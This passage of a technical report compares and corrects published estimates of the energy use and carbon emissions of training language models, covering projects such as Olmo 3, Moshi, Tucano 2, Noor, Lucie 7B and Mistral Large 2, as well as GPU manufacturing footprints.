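**Other equipment.** *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) models Frontier's power use from its components. Each server has four MI250X chips and one main processor. With the chips at 400 watts each and the processor halfway between idle and full power, a server needs 1,969 watts. Power conversion losses raise this to 2,095 watts, and a share of the network switches and cooling pumps brings it to 2,180. That is about 273 watts per die, or 1.36 times the GPU power instead of 1.74. An idle or fully loaded processor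 would change the result by about 5%.

Brewer and colleagues' model overestimated peak power by about 3%, predicting 28.2 megawatts when the meters measured 27.4. Their data are another reason to doubt the 1.74 figure. Applied to Frontier, it implies 348 watts per die before the building's cooling. By the meters, the whole machine draws 362 watts per die at peak, when every GPU and processor is running at full power. A job running its GPUs at about 70% of their limit should draw much less than that.

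**Building overhead.** Frontier's PUE is probably closer to 1, the lowest possible value, than to the Texas cluster's 1.2, because warm water and evaporative cooling towers carry away its heat, which takes less electricity than refrigeration. The table below shows 1.0 and 1.2 as limits.

There are two candidate figures for the carbon intensity of Tennessee's grid. EPA's 2023 average for the Tennessee Valley region is 0.410 kg per kilowatt-hour. TVA, the federal utility that serves the area, gives an average of 0.327 kg for 2025 on its *Carbon Dioxide* page. TVA's figure covers the year Olmo 3 came out and includes power that the utility bought from others. But it counts only CO2, and an adjustment for renewable energy credits lowered it by about 2%. EPA's figure follows the location-based method more strictly but is two years older.

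| Overheads | At EPA's 0.410 kg/kWh (tCO2eq) | At TVA's 0.327 kg/kWh (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|
| As published: 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 | 833 | 665 |
| Frontier's equipment (1.36) and a PUE of 1.2 | 652 | 521 |
| Frontier's equipment (1.36) and a PUE of 1.0 | 543 | 434 |

With Frontier's own equipment in the calculation, the estimate for data generation is 434 to 652 tonnes, and the lower row is probably the better guide. The published figure is too high, but by less than its overheads alone would make it, because the Texas grid is cleaner than EPA's average for the Tennessee Valley. Replacing the published figure would cut Olmo 3's total of 4,251 tonnes by 20 to 240 tonnes, or at most 6%.

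## How large development and data generation are in other projects

Most developers publish a figure only for the final run, so estimating the whole project's footprint means scaling that figure up. *No Language Left Behind* describes doubling as usual, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a doubling for OPT. That would be far too little for Olmo 3, whose project took 5.6 times the GPU-hours of its final runs, even without counting data generation. In other projects the multiplier ranges from 1.3 to 26.

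### Moshi, a new kind of model

Moshi is a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kyutai, a privately funded research lab, built it over nine months and shared its logs with outside researchers. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) counted 3.26 million H100 GPU-hours for the whole project.

| Activity | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
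| Design and tuning, including abandoned directions | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | just under 4% |

Failed runs make up 1,472 of the 3,534 runs in the detailed logs, but they were short, and only four used more than a GPU-year (8,760 GPU-hours). By comparison, 13 of the 80 ablation runs used more than that. The ablations and safety analyses used about three times as much computing as the final runs, mostly after Kyutai had trained the final model.

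The multiplier also varied within the project. Moshi starts from Helium, a text model that Kyutai trained from scratch. Helium's total was about 6.5 times its final run, while the main speech model's total was about 40 times its final run. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty. Developers of text models can test ideas on small models and predict how large ones will behave, but speech-to-speech models have been studied much less, so Kyutai had to do more of its experiments at full scale. Kyutai was also a new lab with no earlier projects to learn from. An established lab can reuse what it learned from previous models, and its count for a new model usually leaves out those earlier experiments.

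López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate the project's emissions at 319 tonnes, with 213 from electricity and 105 from hardware. They had no power logs, so they assumed that the GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power throughout. This assumption makes the final runs' share of emissions equal to their share of GPU-hours. If Moshi's experiments drew slightly less power than its final runs, as Olmo 3's did, the final runs' true share would be slightly higher, but still only about 4%.

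The electricity figure is probably too high. The study's assumptions imply that each eight-GPU server drew about 9.3 kilowatts, while Newkirk and colleagues measured a maximum of about 7.8 for similar servers. At 7.8 kilowatts, electricity would account for about 180 tonnes. But the study also leaves out data collection, data processing and some extra servers that Kyutai rented for three months. The total is low for so much computing mainly because the French grid emitted only 41 grams per kilowatt-hour. On the average US grid, the same electricity would have emitted about 2,000 tonnes.

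### Data generation in Tucano 2

Tucano 2 is a family of open models for Portuguese with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) tracked the energy the GPUs used in each phase of the project.

| Phase | Energy (kWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic text | 14,400 | 69% |
| Training the released models | 3,729 | 18% |
| Ablations | 1,600 | 8% |
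| Evaluation | 1,000 | 5% |
| Total | 20,729 | 100% |

The total corresponds to 7.9 tonnes of CO2eq, without cooling, data processing on ordinary processors or hardware manufacture. (The paper's summary puts data generation at 73%, but its table supports 69%.)

Data generation used so much energy partly because the model that generated the text, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was much larger than the models trained on that text. It has 32 billion parameters and needed about 64 billion operations to generate one token, while training the largest Tucano 2 model took about 22 billion operations per token.

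The final runs' share is 18% in both Olmo 3 and Tucano 2, but for different reasons. Olmo 3's figure excludes data generation, and the rest is experiments. In Tucano 2, most of the rest is data generation, without which training the released models would account for 59% of the energy. A multiplier that covers only experiments would therefore miss most of the footprint of a project like Tucano 2.

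### GPU-hours, energy and tonnes in Noor

The share of a project that goes to development also depends on the unit used to measure it. The difference can be large, as it is for Noor, a set of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) gives figures from which all three shares can be calculated.

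| | Experiments | Main training | Experiments' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (A100) | 16,800 | 60,100 | 22% |
| Electricity (MWh) | 10.7 | 41.6 | 20% |
| Emissions (tCO2eq) | 0.65 | 23.8 | 3% |

The experiments ran in Luxembourg, on electricity with a carbon intensity of 60 grams per kilowatt-hour. Most of the main training took place in the United Arab Emirates, where the carbon intensity was 600 grams. On the Emirati grid, the experiments would have emitted 6.4 tonnes, about ten times as much.

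Lakim and colleagues counted more sources of emissions than most studies do and estimated 36.5 tonnes for the whole project. Data storage in Bahrain accounts for 4.2 tonnes and flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi for 6.4, each more than the experiments emitted. Lakim and colleagues left out hardware manufacture because they lacked data.

Noor's multiplier of 1.3 in GPU-hours is the lowest here, but it is partly a forecast. The project was still under way, and Lakim and colleagues calculated the hours for the main training from model size, token count and chip speed. They also expected problems with the largest model to require considerably more debugging.

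### What companies spend

Large commercial developers rarely publish logs, but some have disclosed what they spend on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of this spending went to final runs at three companies.

| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
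| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

Denain and Wu also estimated the cost of the final runs. They converted each released model's training operations into GPU-hours, as outside carbon estimates do, and multiplied the hours by a rental price. They matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, because most of the work comes before release.

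For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, needs 1.12 million GPU-hours at 25% of peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu considered efficiencies of 15–35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not hardware it owns.

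Morrison and colleagues cite these estimates to support their finding that development took 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. The estimates are consistent with that finding, but they cover whole companies, including basic research and models that were never released to the public. A footprint for one model would normally exclude both.

Development's share would be smaller if measured in operations rather than spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs and so perform fewer operations per dollar. If experiments were half as efficient, final runs with 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the operations. Morrison and colleagues also cite this difference in efficiency, but they wrongly argue that it would make development look even larger when measured in operations.

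The share of energy is probably also higher than the share of spending, because a rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle but draws much less power when idle. Converting energy to tonnes of emissions then depends on where each part of the work took place, as in Noor.

### The percentages in circulation

People quote several percentages for the same projects without saying what each is a percentage of. One widely repeated figure, 50%, comes from the 2025 OLMo study by Morrison, Na and colleagues.

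| | Final runs | Development | Development relative to final runs | Development's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (MWh) | 913 | 459 | 50% | 33% |
| Emissions (tCO2eq) | 312 | 159 | 51% | 34% |
| GPU-hours | 970,000 | 680,000 | 70% | 41% |

Morrison, Na and colleagues correctly wrote that the impact of OLMo's development was about 50% of that of training, which means the final training runs accounted for about two thirds of the total. The 2026 Olmo 3 paper misstates the result as about 50% of total compute, and Bashir and colleagues likewise state that the final run accounted for about half of OLMo's emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues give the correct two thirds.

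The mistake makes the growth between the two projects look smaller than it was. The Olmo 3 paper describes the rise in development's share from 50% to 82.2% as an increase of about 65%. In GPU-hours, the earlier share was 41%, so it doubled. For every GPU-hour in the final runs, development took 0.7 hours in the earlier project and 4.6 in Olmo 3. (The earlier GPU-hour count probably omits two final runs, so the true growth may be larger still.)

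BLOOM's 37% has a similar problem. Bashir and colleagues describe it as the final run's share of total project emissions, but it covers only GPU electricity. When idle power and hardware manufacturing are included, the final run accounts for 41% of the published 124 tonnes, or 36% of the corrected total of about 141. Even the final run's 31% share of GPU-hours may be too high, because the count covers only work on the cluster that hosted that run, as López-Rauhut and colleagues note.

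### Whether one multiplier can work

The table orders the projects by multiplier. The last three rows are based on spending, so they are the least comparable with the others.

| Project or company | Measure | Final runs' share | Total relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | GPU-hours, partly forecast | 78% | 1.3 |
| OLMo | GPU-hours | 59% | 1.7 |
| OPT | Rough estimate of emissions | 50% | 2 |
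| BLOOM | GPU-hours | 31% | 3.2 |
| Llama 1 | Energy, estimated from months of cluster use | 30% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, without data generation | 18% | 5.6 |
| Tucano 2 | GPU energy, with data generation | 18% | 5.6 |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | 4% | 26 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | Spending | 9.6% | 10 |

No single multiplier fits these projects. The Allen Institute's multiplier more than tripled between OLMo and Olmo 3, so even a developer's previous project is a poor guide if the training process has changed. Bashir and colleagues suggest a multiplier of two to three for familiar designs, but the multiplier for Olmo 3, a conventional Transformer, was 5.6.

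The number of training stages accounts for only part of the spread. In Olmo 3, pretraining alone took 3.2 times the GPU-hours of the final pretraining runs. The ratio was twice as high for Helium, which is also a conventional text model and was trained in a single stage.

For recent language models with several stages of post-training, a range of about 4 to 10 would cover Olmo 3, Tucano 2 and the three companies. It would be a guess for any particular model, and it wouldn't cover a new kind of model such as Moshi. The range is safer to apply to GPU-hours or energy than to tonnes of emissions, since the experiments may have run on a different electricity grid.

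### Shared experiments and failed runs

A project total is easier to defend than a total for one model, because most experiments serve several models. Olmo 3's development emitted 2,757 tonnes and led to models of two sizes. The 7B models account for 17% of the energy in the final runs. Dividing the development emissions in that proportion assigns 465 tonnes to the 7B models, while an equal split assigns them 1,379. Their final runs emitted 109 tonnes, so their total could be about 570 or 1,490 tonnes, depending on how the development emissions are divided.

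Neither rule reflects which experiments helped which model. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the development footprint once for the whole model family and listing the models it covers. Anyone who needs a figure for one model can then choose a rule and state it.

Failed runs belong in the project total because they used electricity and because research can't avoid them entirely. Excluding them would also favour developers who label more of their runs as failures. Experiments that come after the final run are harder to classify. Kyutai's late ablations helped it explain and check Moshi, but they couldn't have influenced the finished model. They belong in the footprint of the research project, though arguably not in that of producing the model. The choice makes little difference here, since removing all the ablations and safety analyses would raise the final runs' share only from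 3.8% to 4.3%.

### Borrowed models

Tucano 2's footprint is small partly because three of its four base models began as Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already trained. The Tucano 2 team trained them further on mostly Portuguese text.

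## Life-cycle assessments that include the hardware

A life-cycle assessment (LCA) of a training run counts emissions from the hardware as well as from the electricity. It includes only a share of the hardware's emissions, because the same GPUs serve many projects over their working lives. An LCA can cover a product's whole life, from raw materials through manufacture, transport and use to disposal ("cradle to grave"), or only the stages up to the factory door ("cradle to gate").

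An LCA has to state its functional unit, the thing whose footprint it measures. For AI training, that could be one hour of computing on one GPU or the complete training of one model. An LCA also needs a rule for dividing the hardware's footprint among its users, usually by hours of use. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2024) also apply this rule in *Integrating carbon footprint information in research papers*, the InExtenso tutorial. The result depends on which equipment the LCA includes, how long it lasts and how busy it is.

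### Lucie 7B

Lucie 7B is an open multilingual model from the OpenLLM-France consortium. It was trained for about three months on Jean Zay, the supercomputer used to train BLOOM, but on a newer partition of 364 servers with four H100s each. Following the French "frugal AI" reference AFNOR SPEC 2314, Léobet and colleagues calculated a year's emissions for the whole partition and assigned Lucie a share. The last column below shows their yearly figures divided in the same way.

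| Source | Manufacture (tCO2eq) | Assumed life (years) | Per year (tCO2eq) | Lucie's share (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs | 748 | 10 | 74.8 | 3.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 | 3.0 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Power chain | 268 | 25 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | | | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | | | 223.5 | 11.3 |
| Total | 2,169 | | 417.7 | 21.1 |

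The calculation has three steps:

1. Manufacture and fluids come to 194.2 tonnes a year. The partition's electricity, 10,299 MWh at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, adds 223.5.
2. The GPUs worked about 11.39 million hours in the year, 89% of the hours available. Dividing the total by those hours gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour.
3. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours, which makes 21.1 tonnes.

Léobet and colleagues make a small arithmetic error in one input. They multiply 14 kg of leaked refrigerant by a warming factor of 1,430 and report 15 tonnes, but the product is 20 tonnes. Correcting the error would add about a quarter of a tonne to Lucie's footprint.

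Dividing the electricity among jobs by the hour probably matters more. This method assigns every job the partition's average power, about 750 watts per GPU, including storage but not cooling. Pretraining is more demanding than most jobs. Newkirk and colleagues measured up to about 975 watts per GPU for H100 servers of a different design. Lucie's emissions from electricity may therefore be somewhat higher than the 11.3 tonnes estimated.

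The total also leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, so it covers only the final run. Preparing the text hardly affects the total, since splitting the whole corpus into tokens emitted about 15 kg.

### How lifetime and scope change the hardware share

Léobet and colleagues assumed a ten-year lifespan for the servers because Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work. The OLMo studies assumed four years and, as far as their rate can be reconstructed, counted only the GPUs and servers. Here is Lucie's footprint under different assumptions, with the electricity unchanged.

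| Assumption | Hardware (g per GPU-hour) | Hardware (tCO2eq) | Total (tCO2eq) | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.0 | 9.8 | 21.1 | 46% |
| Servers and GPUs last six years | 21.4 | 12.3 | 23.6 | 52% |
| Servers and GPUs last four years | 26.9 | 15.5 | 26.7 | 58% |
| Only servers and GPUs counted, ten years | 6.6 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 25% |
| Only servers and GPUs counted, four years | 16.4 | 9.4 | 20.7 | 46% |
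| OLMo's rate of 13 g per GPU-hour | 13.0 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 40% |

Recalculating Lucie's hardware emissions with OLMo's shorter hardware lifetime and narrower range of equipment gives 9.4 tonnes, almost the same as the published 9.8. The longer lifetime lowers the published figure by about as much as the extra equipment raises it. Two studies can therefore report similar hardware emissions even if they use different lifetimes and count different equipment.

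Assuming a ten-year life also requires a choice about how to divide the manufacturing emissions among those years. Léobet and colleagues assign a tenth to each year, however much the machines are used. The rule in the InExtenso tutorial divides the emissions by hours of use, so busier years receive more. If the GPUs worked half as many hours in each of their last four years, that rule would raise Lucie's share of the emissions from making servers and GPUs from 3.8 to 4.7 tonnes.

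To cover this wide scope, Léobet and colleagues used 2020 figures, which they scaled up for storage and reused for cooling and the power chain. They don't make clear whether all these figures cover only the H100 partition. If some cover the whole of Jean Zay, the assessment attributes too large a footprint to Lucie. On the other hand, it leaves out the building, which is over 50 years old.

Estimates of hardware emissions per GPU-hour vary more than tenfold across studies. Falk and colleagues counted only the GPU card, spread its emissions over three years of constant use, and got 5.4 grams. BLOOM's 11.2 tonnes for cards and servers work out to 10.4 grams. The hardware figure for GPT-4 in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* comes to about 58 grams, partly because that study assumed the hardware sits idle for half of its three-year life.

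### Why the grid decides hardware's share

Moving a job to another grid changes the emissions from its electricity but not those from making its hardware. Each GPU-hour on Jean Zay's H100s accounts for 17 grams of hardware emissions and uses about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, including storage, cooling and idle time. Electricity and hardware emissions are therefore equal at a carbon intensity of about 19 grams per kilowatt-hour. This is close to the French average, for which Léobet and colleagues used 21.7 grams in 2024 and give 19.6 for 2025.

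Keeping Lucie's hardware at 9.8 tonnes and changing only the grid gives these totals:

| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Electricity (tCO2eq) | Total (tCO2eq) | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 (France, as published) | 11.3 | 21.1 | 46% |
| 41 (France, as in the Moshi study) | 21.3 | 31.1 | 32% |
| 332 (Texas, as in Olmo 3) | 172 | 182 | 5% |
| 800 (coal-heavy grid) | 416 | 425 | 2% |

Hardware's share of the footprint varies widely even among studies of training in France. It is about 13% for Falk and colleagues' version of BLOOM, 22% in the original BLOOM study, 33% for Moshi and 46% for Lucie. The carbon intensity of the electricity falls in the same order, from 90 grams per kilowatt-hour to 57, 41 and 21.7. This decline is partly due to a cleaner grid and partly to differences in method, since the 90 and 57 gram figures are both for France in the same year. The "nearly half" found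 for Lucie therefore applies to one site, in a study that counted a wide range of equipment and used a very low grid factor.

Clean-energy contracts can similarly raise hardware's share of the reported footprint. At OLMo's rate, the hardware for Llama 3.1 would add about 510 tonnes, or 4% of a location-based total. With Meta's market-based figure of zero for electricity, those 510 tonnes would be the entire footprint.

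### Taking an A100 apart

All these rates depend on an estimate of the emissions from making one GPU. Falk and colleagues based their estimate of 141 kg for an A100 with 40 GB of memory on a dismantled card. They dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up most of the components to find out which metals they contained. Excluding transport and disposal, the card's footprint was 127.6 kg, with 82% from the main chip and its memory.

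Using data from the teardown instead of generic data changed the carbon estimate by less than 2%, but raised the estimate for depletion of minerals and metals by about 33%. This is to be expected, because chemical analysis can show how much copper a heatsink contains but not how much electricity a chip factory used. To estimate emissions from chip production, Falk and colleagues used a commercial database of emissions per square centimetre of silicon. When they tried another database for the main chip and memory, the result differed by around 50%. The 141 kg figure is therefore still an estimate rather than a measurement of emissions, though it is better documented than the 150 kg guessed for BLOOM.

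The match with BLOOM's guess is also a little lucky, because BLOOM ran on A100s with 80 GB. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate a card's footprint from three components:

- 1.97 kg for each square centimetre of the main chip
- about 1.84 kg for each gigabyte of memory
- a fixed 33.4 kg for everything else

In this model, another 40 GB of memory adds about 74 kg. Nvidia's data for the H100 imply about half that. An 80 GB A100 might therefore come to 175–215 kg, which would add 0.6 to 1.6 tonnes to BLOOM's footprint.

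The model gives 123 kg for the 40 GB card, close to the 126 kg in *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. The figures are close partly because the model takes its memory and fixed values from that study. ADEME's estimates for eight cards range from 60 to 150 kg each. The 2024 tutorial put the 80 GB A100 at 330 kg, while the newer version of the model implies about 197 kg.

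Manufacturing matters more for other kinds of environmental damage than for climate change. In Falk and colleagues' assessment of GPT-4, making the cards caused less than 3% of the climate impact but 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity, mostly because of the copper in the heatsinks.

### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia now publishes cradle-to-gate footprints for two of its products. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for a board carrying eight H100s, or 164 kg per GPU. The per-GPU figure includes a share of the board, its networking chips and its cooling parts, but not the surrounding server. The consultancy WSP calculated the footprint using suppliers' data for parts that make up over 92% of the weight, and a third party reviewed the calculation. The summary doesn't include enough of the model for outsiders to repeat it.

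| | Eight H100s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (kg CO2eq) | 546 | 1,123 |
| Processors and other chips (kg CO2eq) | 332 | 643 |
| Cooling parts (kg CO2eq) | 230 | 267 |
| Other parts, assembly and transport (kg CO2eq) | 204 | 241 |
| Total (kg CO2eq) | 1,312 | 2,274 |
| Per GPU (kg CO2eq) | 164 | 284 |

NVIDIA's B200 board has a 73% larger footprint than the H100 board, and more than half of the increase comes from memory. NVIDIA reports a 24% reduction in embodied emissions per unit of computation, from 0.66 grams per exaflop (10¹⁸ operations) for the H100 board to 0.50 for the B200.

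Those values match four years of non-stop work at the data sheets' top speed, which assumes that the chip can skip many calculations because they involve zeros. Chips run much slower than that in training, so their manufacturing emissions per operation are several times higher. The 24% reduction still holds if both boards reach the same fraction of their top speed. It doesn't hold if a study allocates manufacturing emissions by GPU-hour, because a B200 then has 73% higher emissions per hour than an H100 with the same working life.

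Morand and colleagues estimate the H100's footprint at 225 kg, well above Nvidia's 164 kg, and attribute most of the gap to memory. Part of the gap seems to come from comparing different cards. Their formula gives 225 kg only for a card with 96 GB of memory, whereas Nvidia's boards use 80 GB cards, for which it gives about 197 kg. Léobet and colleagues used Nvidia's figure. Substituting 197 kg would raise Lucie's total by about a quarter of a tonne, while shortening the servers' life from ten years to four raises it by 5.7 tonnes. At this site, the surrounding equipment and its working life affect the total far more than the choice of GPU figure.

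In December 2026, NVIDIA's *Every Watt Counts* announced that the company had met a target to cut emissions per petaflop of performance by 75%. The target covers emissions from using its GPUs, but not from manufacturing them.

### Mistral Large 2

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) gives 20,400 tonnes for Mistral Large 2, the largest published LCA figure for a language model in this report. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The figure uses location-based electricity emissions and includes processors, cooling and hardware manufacture as well as the GPUs' electricity.

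Mistral introduces the number as the footprint of training, but also describes it as the total "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) confirms that the study covered both training and inference (answering users' requests). Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off date, so the 18 months may include development or the use of earlier models, but Mistral doesn't explain.

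The 20,400 tonnes therefore isn't comparable to a training-only figure such as the 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, but if the count is complete, training emitted less than 20,400 tonnes. Mistral also gives 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from its assistant. A billion such answers would emit 1,140 tonnes, and ten billion would emit 11,400, more than half of the total. Mistral doesn't give the number of answers, so emissions from use can't be subtracted from the total. It proposes an indicator that would show the share from use, the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impacts, but suggests that companies keep it internal and disclose it only if they wish.

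Hardware's share of total emissions is not reported precisely. Carbone 4 says electricity is the main source of emissions and calls hardware's share significant. Mistral AI had to approximate the manufacturing emissions of its GPUs because no reliable inventory was available.

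## Putting the reported totals on a common basis

The seven totals below, from studies described earlier, range from 21 to 8,930 tonnes. Each is based on a different combination of activities, power data, overheads and electricity grids.

| | Activities counted | Power method | Overhead | Hardware manufacture | Grid factor (kg/kWh) | Energy (MWh) | tCO2eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Final run | Measured, with a share of the server | PUE of 1.10 | No | 0.429 | 1,287 | 552 |
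| BLOOM | Final run | GPUs at rated power | Measured idle power and infrastructure | GPUs and servers | 0.057 | 690 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Final run, stages not separated | GPUs at rated power | Not stated | No | Not stated | 21,600 (GPUs only) | 8,930 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Final run | GPU power logged on one server | PUE of 1.2 | No | 0.332 | 157 | 52 |
| Lucie 7B | Final run | Whole partition metered, then divided by GPU-hours | Servers, storage and cooling | All equipment | 0.0217 | 520 | 21.1 |
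| Olmo 3 32B | Final runs, all stages | GPU power, mostly logged | 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 | No | 0.332 | 1,619 | 537 |
| Olmo 3 project | Data generation, development and final runs | GPU power, partly estimated | 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 | GPUs and servers | 0.332 | 12,300 | 4,251 |

Some of the energy figures are derived. Meta reports no energy figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so the 21,600 MWh is the model's GPU-hours multiplied by the chips' rated power. Lucie's 520 MWh is its share of the partition's electricity. The figures for BLOOM and Olmo 3 32B are sums of values that the studies list separately.

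Léobet and colleagues report 21 tonnes for Lucie and mention 31 tonnes for Llama 2 7B, but they make no claim about efficiency because the grids, chips and training text all differed.

### The procedure

Putting two totals on a common basis takes up to five steps:

1. Recover the energy. If a study doesn't report it, subtract any hardware emissions from the total and divide the rest by the grid factor. For Lucie, 11.3 tonnes divided by 0.0217 gives about 520 MWh.
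2. Match the activities by removing every stage that only one of the studies counted.
3. Match the overhead, so that both energy figures cover the same equipment.
4. Multiply both energy figures by the same grid factor.
5. Divide by parameters, tokens or operations, if the question is about efficiency.

Hardware emissions must be subtracted before the division because they don't depend on the grid where the model was trained. Dividing Lucie's full 21.1 tonnes by 0.0217 tonnes per MWh would give 972 MWh, nearly twice the correct figure.

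Estimating a run's energy use is much harder when a developer publishes only the number of operations. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about a tool for tracking training emissions, estimated GPT-3's energy use by assuming that its V100 GPUs ran at their peak speed of 130 trillion operations per second. At 250 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.125, this gives about 189 MWh. Patterson and colleagues used OpenAI's measurements to calculate 1,287 MWh, almost seven times as much. The GPUs ran slower than assumed, which accounts for a factor of 5.3, and most of the rest comes from their higher power draw.

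When two studies cover different activities, removing the extra activities from the wider study is safer than adding the missing ones to the narrower study. Removing data generation from the Olmo 3 total takes one subtraction, but adding development to the Llama 3.1 total would require guessing how much development Meta did.

Dividing by parameter count comes last because it doesn't remove any of the other differences. Lucie's training used more energy than OLMo 2 7B's, but Lucie looks more efficient because its reported footprint is 3 tonnes per billion parameters, compared with 7.4 for OLMo 2 7B.

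### The seven totals after adjustment

The next table recalculates the totals for final runs only, including electricity for the whole facility but excluding hardware manufacture. Every total uses a grid factor of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour, the US average that *LLaMA* applied to its own models and to OPT and BLOOM. Because the factor is the same for every run, the tonnes compare energy use and are not estimates of what each run emitted.

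| | Adjustment | Energy (MWh) | Recalculated tCO2eq | Reported tCO2eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Other equipment added (1.74) | 273 | 105 | 52 |
| Lucie 7B | Hardware removed | 520 | 200 | 21.1 |
| BLOOM | Measured power throughout, hardware removed | 564 | 217 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3 | Grid factor only | 1,287 | 495 | 552 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Grid factor only | 1,619 | 623 | 537 |
| Olmo 3, both sizes | Data generation, development and hardware removed | 1,947 | 750 | 4,251 |
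| Llama 3.1 405B | 650 W per GPU, other equipment (1.74) and a PUE of 1.1 | about 38,000 | about 15,000 | 8,930 |

The adjustments for Llama 3.1 405B are the least certain. They assume that its H100s drew as much power as those that pretrained Olmo 3 32B, and that Meta's PUE was still the 1.1 it used for Llama 1.

Recalculating the totals reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from about 420 to about 140. Most of the remaining gap reflects how much computing each run needed. If Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the 8B model did, it needed about 217 times as many operations as OLMo 2 7B. The order also changes, since Lucie has the smallest reported footprint but OLMo 2 7B used the least energy.

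### Recalculation: Olmo 3 and the earlier OLMo models

The total reported for Olmo 3, 4,251 tonnes, is 8.6 times the 493 tonnes reported for the earlier series. The table adjusts for the differences between the two studies one at a time.

| Step | Olmo 3 (tCO2eq) | Earlier models (tCO2eq) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 4,251 | 493 | 8.6 |
| Without hardware manufacture | 4,079 | 471 | 8.7 |
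| Without data generation | 3,404 | 471 | 7.2 |
| Without the 1.74 factor | 1,956 | 471 | 4.2 |
| Without post-training (estimated) | about 1,550 | 471 | 3.3 |

The 1.74 factor makes the most difference. Morrison and colleagues applied it to Olmo 3, but Morrison, Na and colleagues didn't apply it to the earlier models, even though those also ran on servers with processors, memory and fans. Removing it from the Olmo 3 total therefore corrects a difference in method.

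Removing data generation, in contrast, leaves out some real growth. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on the newest of the earlier models, describes about 6.5 billion tokens of mathematics text rewritten by a 7B Qwen model. At two operations per parameter per token, generating this text took about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number needed to train OLMo 2 7B. The earlier study doesn't list this work, but the emissions from it must have been very small compared with Olmo 3's 675 tonnes for data generation. Keeping those 675 tonnes and removing only the hardware and the 1.74 factor gives 2,344 tonnes for Olmo 3, five times the earlier total. This ratio is a better estimate of the growth in the whole project's electricity emissions than 4.2, which compares only training and experiments.

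The last row of the table is less certain because it divides Olmo 3's development emissions by GPU-hours. The 2025 study focused on pretraining, but OLMo 2 also went through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. These stages were small compared with Olmo 3's. Reinforcement learning for the 7B OLMo 2 model was limited to 100,000 answers of at most 2,048 tokens each, for a maximum of about 0.2 billion tokens. For the 7B Think version of Olmo 3, the trainer processed about 8.7 billion tokens.

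Applying the same grid factor to every run barely changes the comparison. The earlier total counts a Finnish run as zero emissions and another run at nearly twice the Texas rate, and these differences almost cancel out. With PUE applied consistently, the earlier project used 1,410 to 1,440 MWh, which would produce 469 to 479 tonnes at the Texas rate, close to the published 471.

Almost all of the growth came from experiments:

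| | Olmo 3, without the 1.74 factor (tCO2eq) | Earlier models (tCO2eq) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 372 | 312 | 1.2 |
| Development | 1,584 | 159 | 10 |

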